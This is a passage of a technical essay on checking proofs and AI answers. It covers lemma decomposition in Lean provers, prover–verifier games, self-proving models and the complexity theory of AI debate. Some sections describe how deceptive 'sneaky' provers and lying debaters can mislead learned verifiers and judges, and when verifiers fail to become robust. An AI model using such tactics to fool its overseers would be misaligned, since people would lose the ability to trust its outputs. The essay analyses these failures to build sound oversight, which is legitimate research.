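In the toy tasks of 2018, H mostly had to rely on X's answers without checking them. To find where an item ends up after 40 shuffles, the hand-coded H asked X where it would be after 20, then asked the same question again from that position. If X's first answer was wrong, the second question started from the wrong position. In another task, finding shortest routes through a network, H could partly check X's answers. When X named the first stop on a route, H looked up whether that stop was directly connected to the start, and gave up if it wasn't. But H had no direct way to confirm that the stop was on a *shortest* route.

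The system still learned all five tasks. It needed only modestly more training steps than ordinary supervised learning, but about twice the computation per question. Some errors passed upwards. Christiano and colleagues report that at each level of recursion, H and X together were slightly less accurate than X alone was one level below, because H needed several correct answers from X at once.

They also say that if an external measure of quality existed, nobody would have to propose a decomposition, because an AI system could search for whatever worked best. This is how they distinguish amplification from Expert Iteration, a family of methods that includes AlphaZero, in which a search procedure improves a model against an external objective. A kernel provides such an objective when it acts as judge, so splitting a theorem into lemmas becomes one search technique among others, worth using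 only if it finds proofs faster.

### When lemmas save work

Suppose a proof has ten independent parts, and a prover gets each part right half the time. If it writes the whole proof at once, it needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts on average. If the kernel checks each part separately, the prover needs two attempts per part on average, or 20 short attempts in total.

*Prover Agent* (2025) proves results along these lines under simplifying assumptions, including that subgoals do not interfere with one another. Lemmas reduce the required number of attempts exponentially and help with hard theorems, while easy ones are better attempted directly. The best lemmas are roughly equally difficult. Suppose a prover succeeds on a theorem in 1% of attempts. If the theorem splits into two lemmas with a 10% success rate each, the prover needs 20 attempts on average. If it splits into one lemma at 50% and another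 at 2%, the prover needs 52, nearly all of them on the harder lemma.

These calculations assume that someone has already found suitable lemmas, which is the part of amplification that remains unsolved. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025), a system that tries to prove a theorem directly and splits it only if that fails, prompts its language model for sketches that meet three conditions. The lemmas must together imply the theorem, each must be provable on its own, and each must be simpler than the theorem without being trivial. The kernel can check the first condition immediately. The second stays open until the prover finds proofs or a refutation. The kernel can't measure simplicity, so it would accept a sketch whose "lemma" restates the theorem in other words.

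### How recent provers split theorems

*Hilbert* (2025) describes a prover that plans first. It searches Mathlib for relevant theorems, and a language model then turns an informal proof into a Lean sketch with a placeholder for each subgoal. The model rewrites each subgoal as a separate theorem, with the context it needs and without irrelevant assumptions, then replaces the placeholder in the sketch with a reference to that theorem. The separate theorems still contain placeholders, which the prover has to replace with proofs.

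*MechMath* (2026) works the other way round and splits a proof where it fails. A component called the Sorrifier runs a complete attempt through Lean and replaces the faulty parts with `sorry`. Each gap becomes a new subgoal, and the process repeats. If a prover wrote good arguments for L1 and L2 above and a bad one for L3, only L3 would remain to be proved. Since L3 is false, more work on it would not help, but the method would keep the plan that led to it. MechMath also puts each extracted subgoal through a two-stage evaluation before accepting it.

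Some ways of splitting a statement into lemmas follow from its form. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), a system for proving that programs behave correctly, lists several in its instructions to the language model. A claim "P and Q" becomes two lemmas. A proof by induction becomes a base case and a step from each case to the next. To show that A equals D, the model can show A = B, B = C and C = D. Lemmas like these are easy to recombine, but the model still has to find B and C, and a poor choice can make one of the equations false.

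Splitting a theorem into lemmas can introduce errors, because a language model copies out the lemmas and may change them. *DreamProver* (2026), which builds a library of lemmas for reuse on later theorems, repeatedly instructs its model not to alter a subgoal's conclusion. A model that does so anyway may spend its effort on a lemma that doesn't fit the parent proof. But this mistake can't lead the system to accept a false theorem if it checks the assembled proof against the original statement. The system in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) does this by inserting the subgoal proofs into the parent proof and rerunning Lean on the result.

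Lean can also provide feedback on unfinished proofs. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) relies on Lean reporting errors tactic by tactic. A tactic without an error is a verified step even if the rest of the proof fails, so a developer can use it as a training signal. But a verified step isn't always useful. If the goal is "P or Q" and only Q is true, Lean still accepts a tactic that commits the prover to proving P, which is impossible.

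Provers that split theorems into lemmas may also search a library, repair proofs using Lean's error messages and call their models many times. Any of these could raise a prover's benchmark score, so the score alone does not measure how much the splitting contributed. Measuring that requires running the same prover with the same computing budget, with and without lemmas.

### Games in which the verifier learns

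In most prover–verifier games, the verifier is a trained model rather than a fixed checker, so its soundness depends on training and can be affected by small details of the rules. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of their game, which differ in who commits to a strategy first and when the players see the problem. If the verifier sees the problem before committing, it can settle on the right answer and ignore the prover, so no method of checking proofs emerges. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that reveal nothing. If both commit at once, before the problem appears, a sound protocol is a stable outcome, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the prover.

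Only two versions guarantee that every equilibrium gives a complete and sound protocol. In both, the verifier commits before the problem appears. A proof checker meets this condition automatically, since its rules are public and fixed before anyone states a theorem.

Anil and colleagues tested their trained verifiers by freezing them and continuing to optimise the prover. In a visual search task, a verifier that had trained against a self-interested prover rejected every false claim from the improved prover, and 99% of false claims when an optimiser adjusted the messages directly. A verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none. (The tables label this measure "precision" and the captions call it "specificity". It must be specificity, the share of false claims rejected, because the second verifier scored zero while accepting every true claim, and its precision could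 not have been zero.) Even the better verifier was not guaranteed to be sound, because the optimiser might have missed some convincing false proofs.

Kirchner and colleagues found that for language models, soundness depended on the verifier's size, measured by the computation used in its initial training. After the first round of the game, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computation withstood all three types of attack they tried, each lasting up to 8,000 training steps. With a thousandth, two of the attacks still succeeded until the fourth round. But a verifier as large as the prover failed to become more robust in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

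An exact checker makes the sneaky prover pointless. The checker rejects every invalid proof, so the sneaky prover never earns a reward and its attempts can't improve the checker.

### Self-proving models

The alternative is to fix the verifier and train only the prover. Hammond and Adam-Day contrast their own learned verifiers with the hand-crafted ones in this approach. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that researchers have mainly used prover–verifier games for training, whereas a fixed verifier can check each answer when a user receives it.

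In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) describe a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. He knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but the score doesn't show whether this particular answer is correct. If the model can also prove its answer to a sound verifier, he can check it.

Let V be a verifier and μ a distribution of questions. A model is β-self-proving if, for a random question from μ, it gives an answer and convinces V that the answer is correct with probability at least β. If V's soundness error, the highest probability with which it accepts a wrong answer, is s, then at least a fraction β − s of the model's answers are correct.

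Soundness is the stronger of the two guarantees. It is a property of V and covers every question and every prover, including badly trained ones. The success rate β is a property of the model, averaged over questions from μ. Training can raise β but does not affect s. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes this combination as standard soundness with a relaxed form of completeness.

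Amit and colleagues trained small models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. A proof consists of two more integers. For 252 and 198, the answer is 18, and the integers 4 and −5 prove it, because 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must divide the left-hand side, so it also divides 18. Since 18 divides both numbers, it is their greatest common divisor. A model that answered 9 could not prove it, because every such combination of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18. The soundness error is therefore zero.

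They tried two main training methods. In transcript learning, the model imitates proofs that the verifier has accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own proofs and learns only from those that pass. Reinforcement learning needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds, so they used transcript learning first. A variant, annotated transcript learning, also showed the model intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, which produces the two integers.

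| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Accuracy hardly changed, while the share of answers with a valid proof varied widely. With plain transcript learning, the verifier rejected 39.7% of answers. Correct answers without a valid proof made up 38.5% of all answers, or about 97% of those rejected. Even with annotations, about two thirds of rejected answers were correct. Although an accepted proof guarantees that the answer is correct, a rejection is poor evidence that it is wrong.

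Training on intermediate steps helped more than reinforcement learning and took 100,000 iterations rather than four million. When Amit and colleagues showed the models more steps, the models proved more answers. They also proved answers for which Euclid's algorithm takes more steps than they had seen, which they could not have done by carrying out only those steps. The steps are not separately checked lemmas, but in this ablation intermediate results greatly improved a prover while the verifier stayed the same.

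Amit and colleagues note that provers for Lean and similar systems also count as self-proving models. AlphaProof was trained in much the same order, first on human proofs and then by reinforcement learning from the kernel's verdicts. Amit and colleagues' own method is limited because it needs a separately trained model for each task, such as finding common divisors. Lean's kernel can check proofs of any statement in its language, so a single model can train on every kind of theorem with the same verifier.

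### Proofs that people can understand

Kirchner and colleagues call a prover legible to a verifier if the verifier accepts the prover's correct solutions and rejects any incorrect ones, including misleading ones. By this definition, every valid Lean proof is perfectly legible to Lean's kernel, even if it is too obscure to be of use to a reader. Training a prover against the kernel therefore doesn't reward clear writing. Training did reward it in Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, because the verifier was a small, weak model that had trouble with some of the same things as people do.

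They tested this by giving human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. A model trained only for correct answers began to solve each problem several times, and later wrote largely unintelligible text that still ended in the right answer. The contractors became slower and less accurate at judging its work. When the model was trained against a small verifier instead, the contractors became faster and more accurate over successive rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and much more often correct. The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch, although this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

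This legibility came with lower accuracy. According to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, the model reached 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct. In their own experiment with smaller models, a solver scored 57.0%, a prover trained in the ordinary game scored 22.3%, and a translator that rewrote the solver's work scored 56.9%. But the prover in the ordinary game could not reason before writing its solution, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could explain part of the gap. They also did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to follow.

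A separate translator makes even more sense for formal proofs. Once the kernel has accepted a proof, another model can write an explanation of it. A bad explanation would mislead readers about why the theorem is true, but the theorem would still be proved. Legibility training is therefore no longer needed to decide which theorems to accept, but it could still help people learn a proof's method and apply it elsewhere.

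However, Kim and Lee's method would need a stricter test of faithfulness than a matching final answer. For a proof, the final answer is always that the theorem holds, so a translator could pass with an argument that is wrong or unrelated to the proof.

The kernel could help train a model to explain proofs better. Kirchner and colleagues' game uses problems with known answers so that solutions can be labelled right or wrong. For formal proofs, the kernel can supply those labels. A developer could take valid proofs and subtly broken ones, have a model explain both, and reward explanations that help a small verifier tell them apart without access to the kernel. Neither team has tried this with formal proofs. Success on school arithmetic, with readers limited to 45 seconds, is also weak evidence about research mathematics, where a reader may need weeks.

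Lemmas may explain a proof more reliably than a summary in ordinary language. A summary might misdescribe the proof, but the kernel has checked that the theorem follows from the lemmas. The corrected sketch above, with 3 and 8 in place of 4 and 6, explains why the theorem is true. A reader can follow how its three lemmas fit together and leave their proofs to the kernel. However, provers select lemmas because they are easy to prove, so many of them may be technical facts that explain little. A developer could reward a prover for choosing, among the sets of lemmas that work, the one that readers find clearest.

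## One line of play against a complete proof

In a debate over whether a statement has a proof, A can settle the matter by submitting a single string, the proof. Other claims cover far more than A can show the judge. If A claims that Black can force a win from some position in Go, A is claiming that Black has a good reply to everything White might do. The rules of Go determine exactly who won a finished game, and no argument can change the result. But they determine only the result of the game that was played, and winning one game does not prove that Black's first move was best, or even sound.

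### Plays and strategies

A play is one sequence of moves from start to finish. A strategy fixes a reply to every move the opponent could make. The judge in a debate sees only one play, but a proof that A can force a win must show that a whole strategy wins.

Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, make the distinction precise with a tree. Each point is a position, each branch is a move, and each path from the root to a tip is a play. A strategy for A keeps one branch wherever A moves and every branch wherever B moves. It wins if A wins at every tip that remains. Any strategy for A and any strategy for B share exactly one path, which is the play that results when the two are used against each other.

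One line of play can still be good evidence about the tree. Irving and colleagues point out that an amateur who watches two professionals play a single game of Go can reasonably guess that the winner is the better player, even without being able to evaluate any of the moves. They expect debate to work the same way, as long as both debaters are strong.

Their experiment with handwritten digits shows how much a liar can gain from the parts of the tree that the judge never sees. In the main version, the liar had to name a false digit before anyone revealed a pixel. In another version, the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong digit, so it could argue for a 3 after one sequence of pixels and for an 8 after another. A judge who saw only one play would not see the inconsistency. With six pixels, this freedom reduced the judge's accuracy from 88.9% to 74.4%.

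### A game with three moves

The formula

∃x ∀y ∃z (x ∨ y) ∧ (y ≠ z)

means "there is an x such that, for every y, there is a z such that x or y is 1, and y differs from z". Each letter stands for 0 or 1. As a game, A chooses x, B chooses y, and A chooses z. The judge then checks the two conditions, and A wins if both hold.

| A's opening x | B's reply y | A's best answer z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
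| 1 | 0 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 0 | 0 | none | B |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | A |

A can always win by opening with 1 and then choosing the opposite of y. Opening with 0 is a mistake, because B can reply 0 and the first condition fails. But if B mistakenly replies 1, A answers 0 and wins. The judge's verdict on that play is correct, but it doesn't show that 0 was a good opening.

Longer games make the problem worse. Suppose A claims that if B names any 30 binary digits, at least one of them will be a 1. A competent B names 30 zeros and refutes the claim. A B that picks digits at random wins on average one play in about 1.07 billion, so a million random plays would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the false claim. An exact judge reports each result correctly, but how much the results reveal about the claim depends on how well B plays.

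A proof of the three-move formula doesn't depend on B at all. In Lean it looks like this:

```
example : ∃ x : Bool, ∀ y : Bool, ∃ z : Bool,
    (x || y) = true ∧ y ≠ z :=
  ⟨true, fun y => ⟨!y, by cases y <;> decide⟩⟩
```

Lean writes 1 as `true` and "or" as `||`. The last line contains A's whole strategy. `true` is the opening, and `fun y => …` is a function that answers any reply y with `!y`, which means "not y". The remaining code makes Lean confirm both conditions for each value of y. The kernel checks the result once, and no opponent has to move.

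### How large a strategy can be

In a game of 60 alternating moves, B makes 30 choices. If each choice is between two options, a strategy for A, written out in full, covers 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 plays of 60 moves each. A judge that could check a million plays a second would need about 18 minutes to check them all. If B made 100 choices, the same judge would need about 40 million billion years.

A general argument often makes this unnecessary. If each of B's choices is a binary digit and A only has to reply with a different one, the rule "always answer with the opposite" covers all billion plays, and a short proof by induction shows that it works. *Semi-Algebraic Proof Systems for QBF* (2025) discusses a less obvious example: one player sets n binary digits, and the other must then reply with a 1 exactly when an odd number of them are 1s. This rule is the only winning strategy, and it fits in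 one sentence although it covers 2ⁿ plays.

More generally, a strategy can be a set of functions, one for each of A's moves, that calculate the move from B's earlier choices. *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (2025) explains that the strategy wins if substituting these functions into the formula makes it true for all of B's choices. But the judge still has to check this, and nobody knows a fast general method for doing so.

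An opponent can help here even if A has compressed the strategy. A submits the functions, and B then names one sequence of choices for which they fail. The judge checks only that sequence, so a 60-move debate shrinks to two statements. Most complexity theorists doubt that every true formula of this kind has a winning strategy with a short description that the judge can run quickly. If every one did, two statements would be enough for every question in PSPACE.

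Some true formulas have only long proofs in particular proof systems. In many systems designed for formulas of this kind, a program can efficiently extract a winning strategy from any proof. According to *QRAT Polynomially Simulates Merge Resolution* (2021), a formula whose winning strategies are all hard to compute therefore has only long proofs in such a system. But a different system may have a short proof of the same formula.

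It would be a major discovery if some polynomial-time checker accepted a polynomial-length proof for every true formula of this type and none for any false one. The proofs would be certificates, so deciding whether such a formula is true would be in NP. This problem is also PSPACE-complete, so a computer can translate any problem in PSPACE into it in polynomial time. Every problem in PSPACE would therefore be in NP. Every problem in NP is already in PSPACE, so the two classes would be equal. Researchers have neither proved nor ruled out that NP = PSPACE.

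### A disputed claim that short proofs always exist

The logicians Gordeev and Haeusler say they have such a guarantee. They work in a logic whose only connective is "if … then", where deciding whether a formula is provable is also PSPACE-complete. Gordeev (2019), in *Proof Compression and NP Versus PSPACE. Part 2*, starts from a tree-shaped proof of polynomial height, which may have exponentially many lines. He merges all occurrences of the same formula on each level, so that the whole proof has polynomial size.

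Chavrimootoo, Ferland and Gibson (2022), in *A Closer Look at Some Recent Proof Compression-Related Claims*, object that the construction covers only formulas built from "if … then", although the original claim was about a richer logic. Jeřábek (2023), in *A simplified lower bound for implicational logic*, accepts that short proofs for those formulas would be enough to prove NP = PSPACE, but proves that some of them have only exponentially long proofs in the merged form.

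Jeřábek's hard formulas concern graphs, which are networks of points in which some pairs are joined by a line. For any graph on 100 points, a second graph can be formed by joining exactly the pairs that the first leaves unjoined. The formulas express that the two graphs cannot both be coloured with nine colours each so that joined points always differ. This is impossible because every pair of points is joined in one graph or the other, so each point would need a different pair of colours, one from each graph, and only 81 such pairs exist. This general argument is short, but Jeřábek shows that proofs of the formulas in Gordeev and Haeusler's system become exponentially long as the number of points grows.

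In their reply, *A note on Jeřábek's paper 'A simplified lower bound for implicational logic'*, Gordeev and Haeusler (2026) maintain that NP = PSPACE. Merging formulas creates new paths through a proof, and some of these lead from the conclusion back to an assumption that the proof never discharges. Jeřábek's theorem is about systems that forbid such paths. Gordeev and Haeusler say their system forbids them only among "regular" paths, so his lower bound does not apply to it.

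They are right that a lower bound for one system leaves the question open for others. But their argument requires a definition of "regular" that a judge can check quickly and that never admits an unprovable formula. The note works through one small example and asserts that suitable conditions exist in general, which is weak support for a result that would contradict what most complexity theorists expect. Jeřábek also reports a separate objection, that merging introduces no new formulas and would therefore contradict established lower bounds in ordinary logic as well.

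### Debate decides exactly the questions in PSPACE

Debate does not require short proofs. A debate decides a type of question if its moves have polynomial total length, its judge runs in polynomial time, and A has a winning strategy exactly when the answer is "yes".

*Theorem.* Debates can decide every question in PSPACE, and no others.

*Proof.* Debates cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can find out whether A can force a win. It works through the tree of possible plays one path at a time and runs the judge at the end of each path. Working backwards, it marks a position as a win for A if it is A's turn and at least one move leads to a win for A, or if it is B's turn and every move does. At any moment it needs to store only the current path and a few marks along it, and it can reuse that memory for the next path.

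For the other direction, take any question in PSPACE and a computer that answers it with s bits of memory. The computer has at most 2ˢ states. If it ever reaches the answer "yes", it does so within 2ˢ steps, because repeating a state would trap it in a loop. Assume it has a single "yes" state and stays there once it arrives. A claims that the computer is in that state after 2ˢ steps.

A first names the computer's state halfway through. B picks one half of the computation and disputes it, A names the state in the middle of that half, and so on. After s rounds, the dispute concerns a single step, which the judge checks. If the original claim is true, A can name the correct state every time, so both halves are correct and B has no good choice. If the claim is false, at least one half must be wrong whatever state A names, and B can keep picking a wrong half until A has to defend a wrong step.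 A can therefore force a win exactly when the answer is "yes". ∎

For a computer with 1,000 bits of memory, the debate takes 1,000 rounds, although the computation may run for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. The judge has little to do, but A has to know the computer's state after 2⁹⁹⁹ steps, and the theorem doesn't show how A could find it. Irving and colleagues call their version of the theorem an analogy and do not expect machine learning to answer all such questions.

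They also consider games too long for the debate. If the limit is 100 moves, a debater may argue that the game can't be settled within it, and prove this by holding out for all 100 moves against an opponent who is trying to win quickly. The judge then learns that the debate can't settle the question, instead of getting a confident wrong answer.

### Alternation and early debate systems

The theorem predates AI debate. It comes from *Alternation*, a 1981 paper by Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer that introduced a new kind of theoretical computer. The existing model for NP was a machine that may choose between several next steps and accepts if some sequence of choices leads to acceptance. *Alternation* added points at which every choice must lead to acceptance. The paper describes the machine as splitting into copies, one for each choice, which report back to a parent. At some points the parent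 accepts if any copy succeeds, and at others only if all of them do, just as A needs one good move of its own but must survive every move B could make.

Chandra and colleagues proved that such a machine can solve in polynomial time exactly the problems that an ordinary machine can solve with polynomial memory. Their simulation of a computation with s bits of memory takes time proportional to s², which matches the s rounds of roughly s bits in the proof above. With polynomial memory and no time limit, such a machine can solve every problem that an ordinary machine can solve in exponential time. This is why the turn limit in Go matters. Professional games rarely last more than 400 moves, but Irving and colleagues cite artificial games that last more than 10⁴⁷.

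Condon and colleagues reduced the judge's work further. They imagined a voter who has time to read only a few bits of a debate between two candidates. If the candidates use the right format, the voter can still decide any question in PSPACE with high confidence by reading a fixed number of bits and tossing a number of coins proportional to log n, where n is the size of the question.

The result of an ordinary debate can depend on all of its moves together, so sampling a few of them would not work. In the new format, on each turn, a player writes out a piece of their own strategy large enough to answer every challenge so far. The judge reads each player's last piece and looks for the path that the two pieces share. If the path is a complete play, the judge evaluates it. Otherwise a player has stalled, so the judge picks an earlier pair of turns at random and compares it with the last pair.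 An honest player's earlier pieces always fit inside their final one, but a player can't stall for many turns without breaking the rules or contradicting their final piece.

An honest player with a true claim always wins. For a formula with n variables and a debate of g rounds, the judge accepts a false claim with probability at most 2(n − 1)/(g − 3), so with 61 variables, 12,003 rounds reduce the risk to at most 1%. The judge reads at most four of those rounds. A further construction encodes the moves so that the judge needs only a few bits from each round. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, later made such debates much shorter, with a length almost proportional to the size of the circuit that defines the ordinary debate.

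An opponent can also help a much weaker judge with easier questions. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) studies judges whose memory is fixed regardless of the question's length. With an opponent, such a judge can handle every question in P. The judge simulates a machine that reads the question in several places at once. It can track only one of these places, which it picks secretly at random, so the prover reports what the machine reads in the others.

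A lie about one of those other places could trap the judge in an endless simulation, so Gezer lets the opponent concede a round as soon as the prover lies. The judge then starts again with a new secret choice. With enough rounds, the judge's chance of catching a prover who lies in every round can be made as high as desired.

### Proofs as winning strategies in a dialogue

In the late 1950s, the German philosopher Paul Lorenzen proposed to explain words such as "and" and "if" by the rules for arguing about them. A proponent asserts a formula and an opponent attacks it. The opponent attacks "p and q" by picking one half and demanding a defence of it. If the formula is "p or q", the proponent picks which half to defend. The opponent attacks "if p then q" by asserting p, and the proponent must then defend q or attack p. The proponent may assert a basic statement such as p only if the opponent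 has already done so. In Lorenzen's account, a formula is valid if the proponent has a winning strategy.

The theorem `swap_and` from the background section becomes a short dialogue. The opponent asserts "p and q", the proponent replies "q and p", and the opponent demands one half. The proponent then attacks "p and q" to make the opponent assert the same half, and repeats it. The proponent's strategy covers both possible demands, though each dialogue includes only one. The Lean proof, `And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)`, also covers both, with one part for each demand.

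Walter Felscher proved rigorously in 1985 that winning strategies correspond to proofs in intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. In his version, the proponent cannot answer the same attack twice, so they can't win with "p or not p". The proponent can't start with p, so they have to choose "not p", which the opponent attacks by asserting p. The proponent could now win by going back and choosing p, but the rules forbid it. Suitably relaxed rules give classical logic, in which "p or not p" is valid.

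This weakens the claim that dialogue explains logic. Ordinary argument does not determine whether a speaker may revise an answer, and logicians can choose the rule that produces the logic they already want. This does not affect Felscher's theorem, which establishes only that two mathematical objects match.

Dutilh Novaes (2020), in *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction*, goes further and argues that deduction grew out of dialogue and remains a dialogical practice. On her account, one person tries to establish a conclusion while a sceptic asks for reasons and looks for counterexamples. People who wrote proofs learned to anticipate the sceptic, until the opponent became part of the method. This would explain why each step of a proof has to hold without exception, since a good sceptic would find any exception. The review *Deduction as a dialogical device* lists this among three features of deduction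 that the book sets out to explain. The others are that a proof should be easy to follow and that people can reason from premises they don't believe.

One objection is that the origin of a practice does not determine what makes its results correct. `swap_and` would be valid even if nobody had ever argued with anyone. Dutilh Novaes can reply that her subject is the human practice, but machine proofs also challenge her account of that practice. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians came to accept the proof although it was too long for people to follow in full, so people can accept a proof that lacks at least one of the three features.

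The results on PSPACE suggest a further limit on replacing an opponent with a written proof. The proof has to deal in advance with every possible reply, either one by one or by a general argument. For every efficient checker, some true claims have no proof of manageable length, unless NP = PSPACE. A live opponent can still test such a claim, because A has to answer only the replies the opponent actually makes.

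## Settling a dispute by finding the first wrong step

A judge can also need an opponent when a complete proof exists and follows exact rules, because the judge may not have time to check it. A judge with one minute of computing time cannot rerun the billion-step program from the background section, but it can check any single step. If A claims that the program prints 7 and B disagrees, B can win by showing the judge one step that A got wrong.

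B can identify the first wrong step in two ways. In bisection, the two sides repeatedly halve the disputed part of the computation until a single step remains. In cross-examination, A commits to the whole computation in advance, and B points straight to the wrong step.

### Counting primes by halves

Irving and colleagues illustrate bisection with the question of how many prime numbers lie below some power of 2. A judge can quickly test whether one number is prime, but there may be too many numbers to test. A therefore states a total, then a count for each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of the counts must be false, because two correct counts would add up to the correct total. B names a false count, A splits that half in the same way, and so on.

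There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose A claims 173, because it has counted 1 as a prime.

| Disputed range | A's count | True count | A's split (lower + upper half) | Half that B disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,023 | 173 | 172 | 98 + 75 | lower |
| 0–511 | 98 | 97 | 55 + 43 | lower |
| 0–255 | 55 | 54 | 32 + 23 | lower |
| 0–127 | 32 | 31 | 19 + 13 | lower |
| 0–63 | 19 | 18 | 12 + 7 | lower |
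| 0–31 | 12 | 11 | 7 + 5 | lower |
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 5 + 2 | lower |
| 0–7 | 5 | 4 | 3 + 2 | lower |
| 0–3 | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 | lower |
| 0–1 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | upper |

After ten halvings, A has to defend the claim that 1 is prime. The judge tests that number, and A loses. The judge has done ten additions and one test instead of 1,024 tests, and doubling the range would add only one more round.

A can't escape by moving the error. If it claims 100 primes in the lower half and 73 in the upper, both counts are false and B can dispute either. If the two counts don't add up to 173, the judge rejects them at once. But if A claims the correct total and splits it correctly every time, B has no false half to dispute, and the dispute ends at a number A has classified correctly.

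B also has to be accurate. If it had disputed the upper half in the first round, where A's count of 75 is correct, A could have defended that count to the end and won. In a 40-round dispute, if B had a 95% chance of picking the right half in each round, independently of the others, it would expose a false claim only about 13% of the time. B therefore needs to know the true counts, which can take a lot of computation. According to Irving and colleagues, the best known method for counting the primes below 2ⁿ takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. For n = 100 that is about a million billion steps, while the judge needs only 100 additions and one test.

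### Halving a long computation

The earlier proof that debate can decide every question in PSPACE applied bisection to the states of a computer. It did not show how A could find the state after, say, 2⁹⁹⁹ steps. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) studied computations that are long but feasible. For a computation with T steps and S bits of memory, they prove that an honest debater needs time proportional to T log T to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and that the judge needs time proportional to S log T.

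An honest A runs the computation once and looks up each middle state when the protocol requires it. An honest B checks A's middle states by rerunning the disputed stretch, then half of it, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of fewer than 2T steps. The log T factor in their time bound covers bookkeeping. The judge reads about log₂ T states of S bits each and checks one step. The billion-step program takes 30 rounds, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. If its memory fits in one megabyte, the judge reads about 30 megabytes.

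Brown-Cohen and colleagues were mainly interested in computations that consult a human, but the theorem also covers those that don't, such as a run of a proof checker. They also treat a closely related case in which A first submits a witness (a certificate) and the two sides then argue about whether it passes a given test. If the witness is a formal proof and the test is the kernel, the disputed claim is "the kernel accepts this proof". To dispute it, B has to rerun the kernel but doesn't need to know how to find proofs.

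Bisection becomes unwieldy when the computation uses a lot of memory. If a kernel needs 64 gigabytes for a large proof and runs for 2⁴⁰ steps, the judge would have to read 40 states of that size, or 2.56 terabytes.

### Writing out every step

With cross-examination, the judge doesn't have to read whole states. A writes out every intermediate result before B says anything. B then names one entry in this transcript, and the judge checks it against the few earlier entries it depends on. The judge's work grows only with log T, however much memory the computation uses.

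In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count exactly how many bits the judge has to read. They call the smallest possible number a question's debate query complexity. They describe the computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one.

For example, suppose a circuit has inputs 1, 0 and 1. Gate 1 computes "first input and second input", which is 0. Gate 2 computes "second input or third input", which is 1. Gate 3 computes "gate 1 and gate 2", which gives the output 0. If A claims the output is 1, its transcript must contain a mistake. If A writes 1, 1, 1 for the three gates, gate 1 is wrong, because "1 and 0" is 0. If A writes 0, 1, 1, gate 1 is right but gate 3 is wrong, because "0 and 1" is 0. B names the wrong gate, and the judge looks up the value A gave for it and the values of its two inputs.

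For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits: log₂ s to identify the gate B has named, one for the gate's claimed value and two for its inputs. If a check uses 2⁴⁰ gates, or about 1.1 trillion, the judge reads only 43 bits. A must write one bit for every gate, about 137 gigabytes, and B must find the wrong one.

The bound covers only what the judge reads. The judge must also identify the two gates that feed the one B has named, and it could not store a trillion arbitrary connections. It does not need to store them all if the circuit repeats a regular pattern, as it would for a kernel that applies the same rules at every step.

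If the circuit is shallow, A doesn't need to write out the gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a second protocol, in which the two sides trace the dispute back from the output. At an "and" gate, the side that says the value is 0 points to an input it says is 0. At an "or" gate, the side that says the value is 1 points to an input it says is 1. The path ends at one of the circuit's original inputs, which the judge looks up. For a circuit with a trillion gates in 40 layers, the debate would take 40 bits and the judge would read one input bit. But a program that runs one step after another usually gives a very deep circuit, so cross-examination suits a kernel better.

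They also prove that if a debate of polynomial length can settle a question, then some debate can settle it with the judge reading only a fixed multiple of log n bits, where n is the length of the question. In that debate, A also writes out the judge's own computation, and B looks for a mistake in it. Their conclusion that a million-bit question needs only about 20 reads, however hard it is, is too optimistic as a general figure. Any question that depends on all million bits needs at least 20 reads, but their upper bound grows with the size of the check. If the check takes n² gates, the bound is again about 43 reads.

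Cross-examination can also settle questions that ordinary debate can't. A could not recite a proof with exponentially many symbols in a debate of polynomial length, but if A is bound to such a proof in advance, the judge can check one step without reading the rest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) credit Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano with introducing the method in 2020. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination can settle any question in NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have certificates of up to exponential length that a computer can check in exponential time.

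Nobody can write out an exponentially long transcript, so the debate needs another way to hold A to one version of it. One option is to question several copies of A that can't communicate. A copy that doesn't know which step B has disputed can't adjust its answer to suit the dispute. With language models, a developer can do this by running the same model again without the earlier messages.

### Refereed delegation

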